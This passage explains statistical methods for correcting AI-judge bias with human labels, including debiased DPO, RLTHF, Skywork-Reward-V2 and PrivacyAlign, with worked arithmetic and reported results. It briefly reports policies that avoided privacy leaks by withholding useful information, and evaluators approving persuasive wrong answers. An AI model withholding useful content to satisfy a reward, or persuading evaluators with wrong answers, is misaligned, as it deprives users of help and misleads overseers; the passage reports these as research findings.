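Once people have labelled a sample, a developer can use it to estimate and subtract an AI judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge prefers model A's response to model B's in 60 percent of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, drawn in the same way, the judge prefers A in 62 percent and people prefer A in 54 percent. The judge therefore overstates the preference for A by an estimated 8 points, and the corrected figure for the 10,000 pairs is

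$$60 - (62 - 54) = 52 \text{ percent}.$$

You can reach the same estimate by starting from the human figure of 54 percent. The judge rated A 2 points lower on the large set than on the small one, which suggests the small set happened to favour A slightly, so the estimate drops to 52 percent.

The precision of the result depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose the judge chose A and people chose B on 70 of the 500 pairs, and the reverse happened on 30. The net difference is 40 pairs, or 8 percent. Counting each disagreement as $+1$ or $-1$ and each agreement as 0, the variance per pair is $0.20 - 0.08^2 = 0.194$. The standard error of the corrected figure is then

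$$\sqrt{\frac{0.194}{500} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 54 percent with a standard error of 2.2 points. The correction removes the bias, but the 10,000 AI labels add only as much precision as about 100 more human labels would. Collecting more AI labels would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave the standard error at nearly 2.0 points.

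A judge with the same 8-point bias but fewer disagreements would be much more useful.

| Disagreements in each direction | Share of the 500 pairs | Standard error after correction | Human labels alone needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 5 | 10% | 1.5 points | About 1,180 |
| 70 and 30 | 20% | 2.0 points | About 600 |
| 145 and 105 | 50% | 3.2 points | About 250 |

In this example, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the 500 human labels alone once disagreements exceed about 24 percent. This is realistic, since Lee and colleagues' judge disagreed with human labels on 22 to 31 percent of pairs. A developer can avoid this loss of precision by giving the AI labels less weight. In the 70-and-30 case, the best weight is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 52.8 percent with a standard error of 1.8 points.

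This method belongs to a family called prediction-powered inference, which combines a few reliable labels with many imperfect ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead uses the human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge answers yes when the correct answer is yes and when it is no, then builds a statistical test from those rates. In the 70-and-30 case, the judge chose A on 89 percent of the pairs where people did and on 30 percent of the others. At those rates, the judge would choose A on the observed 60 percent of all pairs if people preferred A on about 51 percent, so the two approaches give nearly the same answer here.

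### Debiased DPO

Training needs more than a corrected average, because the policy learns from individual pairs. Xia and colleagues therefore apply the same kind of subtraction to the DPO loss and call the method debiased DPO.

The method first computes the ordinary DPO loss on $N$ pairs with AI labels. It then takes $n$ pairs that have both an AI label $\widehat Z$ and a human label $Z$, and computes the loss on each pair twice, once with each label. The average difference between the two estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. Subtracting it gives

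$$\widehat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} \ell(\widehat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{human}} w_i\big[\ell(\widehat Z_i) - \ell(Z_i)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair and $w_i$ is a weight.

When the AI judge and the person agree, the two losses are equal and the correction is zero. Let $m$ be the policy's implied score for the first response minus its implied score for the second. If the judge chose the first response and the person chose the second, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ with the judge's label and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ with the person's. The judge's loss minus the person's is $-m$. If $m$ is 2, for example, the losses are 0.13 and 2.13. Subtracting this difference, weighted by $w_i/n$, adds $w_i m/n$ to the total, so training can lower the loss by reducing $m$, which moves the policy towards the person's choice.

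The weight is needed when the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses came from different models. For each response in a pair, the method divides its probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. The weight is the product of the two ratios. If the first model was twice as likely to write one response and three times as likely to write the other, the weight is 6. Response types that are common in the AI-labelled set but rare in the human-labelled set therefore count for more.

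Xia and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\|\widehat w - w\|\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree, and $\|\widehat w - w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. The constant $\epsilon$ is small when some responses are very improbable under the reference policy. If a better judge cuts disagreement from 40 to 10 percent, the middle term stays the same with a quarter as many human labels.

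In most of their experiments, the researchers made the "AI" labels by reversing a random 40 percent of an existing set of preference labels, rather than by using an AI judge. They then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs to serve as the human sample. The table compares debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with ordinary DPO on the full set of reference labels. Opponents and graders differ between rows, so win rates are comparable only within a row.

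| Task | Source of the "human" labels | Source of the "AI" labels | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All "human" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 40% reversed | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 40% reversed | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 40% reversed | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

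People supplied the human labels only in the second and third rows, and those came from older public datasets. No person judged the trained policies' outputs. A sentiment classifier graded the film reviews, GPT-4o-mini graded the next two tasks, and in the last row Qwen3-30B graded policies trained to match its own preferences.

Random reversals are also an easy kind of error to correct, because they weaken every preference without creating new ones. A response that people prefer 70 percent of the time is still preferred in 54 percent of the labels. The last row is more realistic because a weaker model's errors probably follow patterns. In that row, debiased DPO closed 60 percent of the gap between mixed labels and all "human" labels, compared with 77 to 92 percent in the other rows.

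Xia and colleagues don't compare debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained only on the human-labelled fifth. That comparison matters because, in the earlier arithmetic, AI labels that disagreed with people on 40 percent of pairs made an estimate less precise when given full weight. The experiments show that subtracting the bias works better than mixing the two kinds of label, but not whether using such poor AI labels is better than using the human labels alone.

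### Choosing which pairs people label

Correction usually relies on a random sample of human labels. Another strategy is to send people the pairs the AI judge probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label.

Labels that the reward model strongly supports are probably correct. The method reverses labels that the reward model strongly contradicts, without human review. People start with the pairs ranked next to these, where the contradiction is weaker but the label is still doubtful. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the best-supported AI labels, and the process repeats. On HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, the researchers report matching full human annotation with 6 to 7 percent of the human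 effort.

This works only if the AI judge is right more often than wrong on each kind of pair. If it usually prefers a padded answer to a concise one, the reward model learns the same preference and strongly supports the wrong labels, so people never see them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the best-supported labels, less than 0.1 percent of the data. This check would expose a judge that had misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss an error confined to one topic.

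*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to guide language models that do most of the labelling. When the reward model gets a human-labelled pair wrong, the system retrieves up to eight similar pairs from an unverified pool. When the reward model gets a pair right with confidence $p$, the system retrieves $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which means one pair at 0.9 and four at 0.6. Several language models then label the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels.

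In a test of the first round, filtering the data with unguided language models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models human-labelled examples improved on unguided labelling by 0.9 points. A separate experiment started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and varied the resources available to the human annotators.

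| What annotators could use | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a language model's notes on the task and suitable criteria | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and other tools | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three groups of pairs had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be due to chance. The largest gain suggests that a developer with a fixed budget may do better by giving annotators more help than by buying more quick labels. But that help included language models, so although annotators made the final decision, their labels are less independent of AI judgement than those in HelpSteer3-Preference, which prohibited such tools.

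The later, much larger stage used no new human labels. The finished dataset has 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the largest model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li, however, had found that reversing suspect labels generally worked worse than removing them. Human guidance may have helped the Skywork system identify wrong labels more reliably, but the two projects also used different data and measured different things.

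### Keeping human annotations in the reward

Training a reward model on human labels discards most of what the annotators said about each prompt. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, instead give an AI judge the annotations when it scores new responses. They study AI agents that send messages for a user and may reveal private details from emails, calendars or stored memories. Whether a detail should be shared depends on who will read it and what they expect, so a fixed list of forbidden words is a poor substitute for human judgement.

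The dataset contains 1,350 pairs of responses and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something useful, chose the better response, and explained why. They then saw an AI-written comparison of what the two responses contained and could revise their answers. This let them catch oversights without the AI influencing their first judgement. Two annotators chose the same response 78 percent of the time.

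During reinforcement learning, the policy generates four new responses to a prompt. The judge receives the task, the two original responses and everything the annotators wrote about them, then compares every pair of new responses in both orders. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, so improvements can't come from a stronger model's knowledge.

Tamber and colleagues compared this reward with one from a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels, and one from a program that searched responses for listed words. The table shows the share of test responses that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

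| Policy | No training | Word search | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The trained reward models matched people's preferences on 77 to 83 percent of test pairs, but the policies trained with them often avoided leaks by withholding useful information. These policies omitted something important in 59 to 70 percent of responses, compared with 49 to 56 percent for policies trained with the annotations. One likely reason is that the reward models were not trained on the omission labels, because annotators had marked too few omissions. Using the same starting models as the reward without training or annotations made the policies worse, because those models were so inaccurate at evaluating responses.

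The drawback is that people must annotate every training prompt, here about 2.5 people per prompt. The final results also depend on AI judges, which were given human annotations for each test prompt but not for the new responses they graded. On 30 items labelled by the researchers, giving judges the annotations for the other response in a pair raised their average kappa on leaks from 0.45 to 0.54. The annotators' majority reached 0.62. The evaluation therefore draws on human judgement, but it resembles the method that performed best. Having people compare the new responses directly would be a stronger test.

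### When correction fails

A small human sample may be too noisy to measure the bias it is meant to remove. With 50 pairs instead of 500, the estimate of the 8-point bias in the earlier example would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the data would be compatible with no bias. The same problem arises when a developer has 500 labels but wants a separate correction for each of ten topics.

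Reweighting fails on responses unlike those that people labelled. Suppose every token in a 100-token response is 5 percent more likely under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set than under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. The ratio for that response is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000. One person's choice could then outweigh thousands of others. If the human-labelled set contains nothing like the new responses, there is no label to reweight. Training changes what the policy writes, so a correction measured on the starting model's responses can become outdated.

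No statistical correction removes a bias that the human labels share. If people overrate A by 5 points because it sounds confident, the corrected estimate in the earlier example is still 52 percent when it should be 47, and its standard error is still 2.0 points. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved persuasive wrong answers, so any method that treated their judgements as the truth would reproduce such an error. Missing context has a similar effect. PrivacyAlign's annotators saw the two responses but not the agent's full records, so they could easily overlook a useful detail that both responses omitted.

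Removing a suspected bias without checking it against people can also backfire. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted a judge's rankings for length on machine-written summaries whose length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores. After the adjustment, the judge identified 43% of the top summaries, down from 52%, averaged over 20 articles. The longer summaries may really have been better, or the people who scored them may have liked length for its own sake. The scores can't show which is true, but someone with the source article and enough time could check whether the extra sentences add anything true and important.
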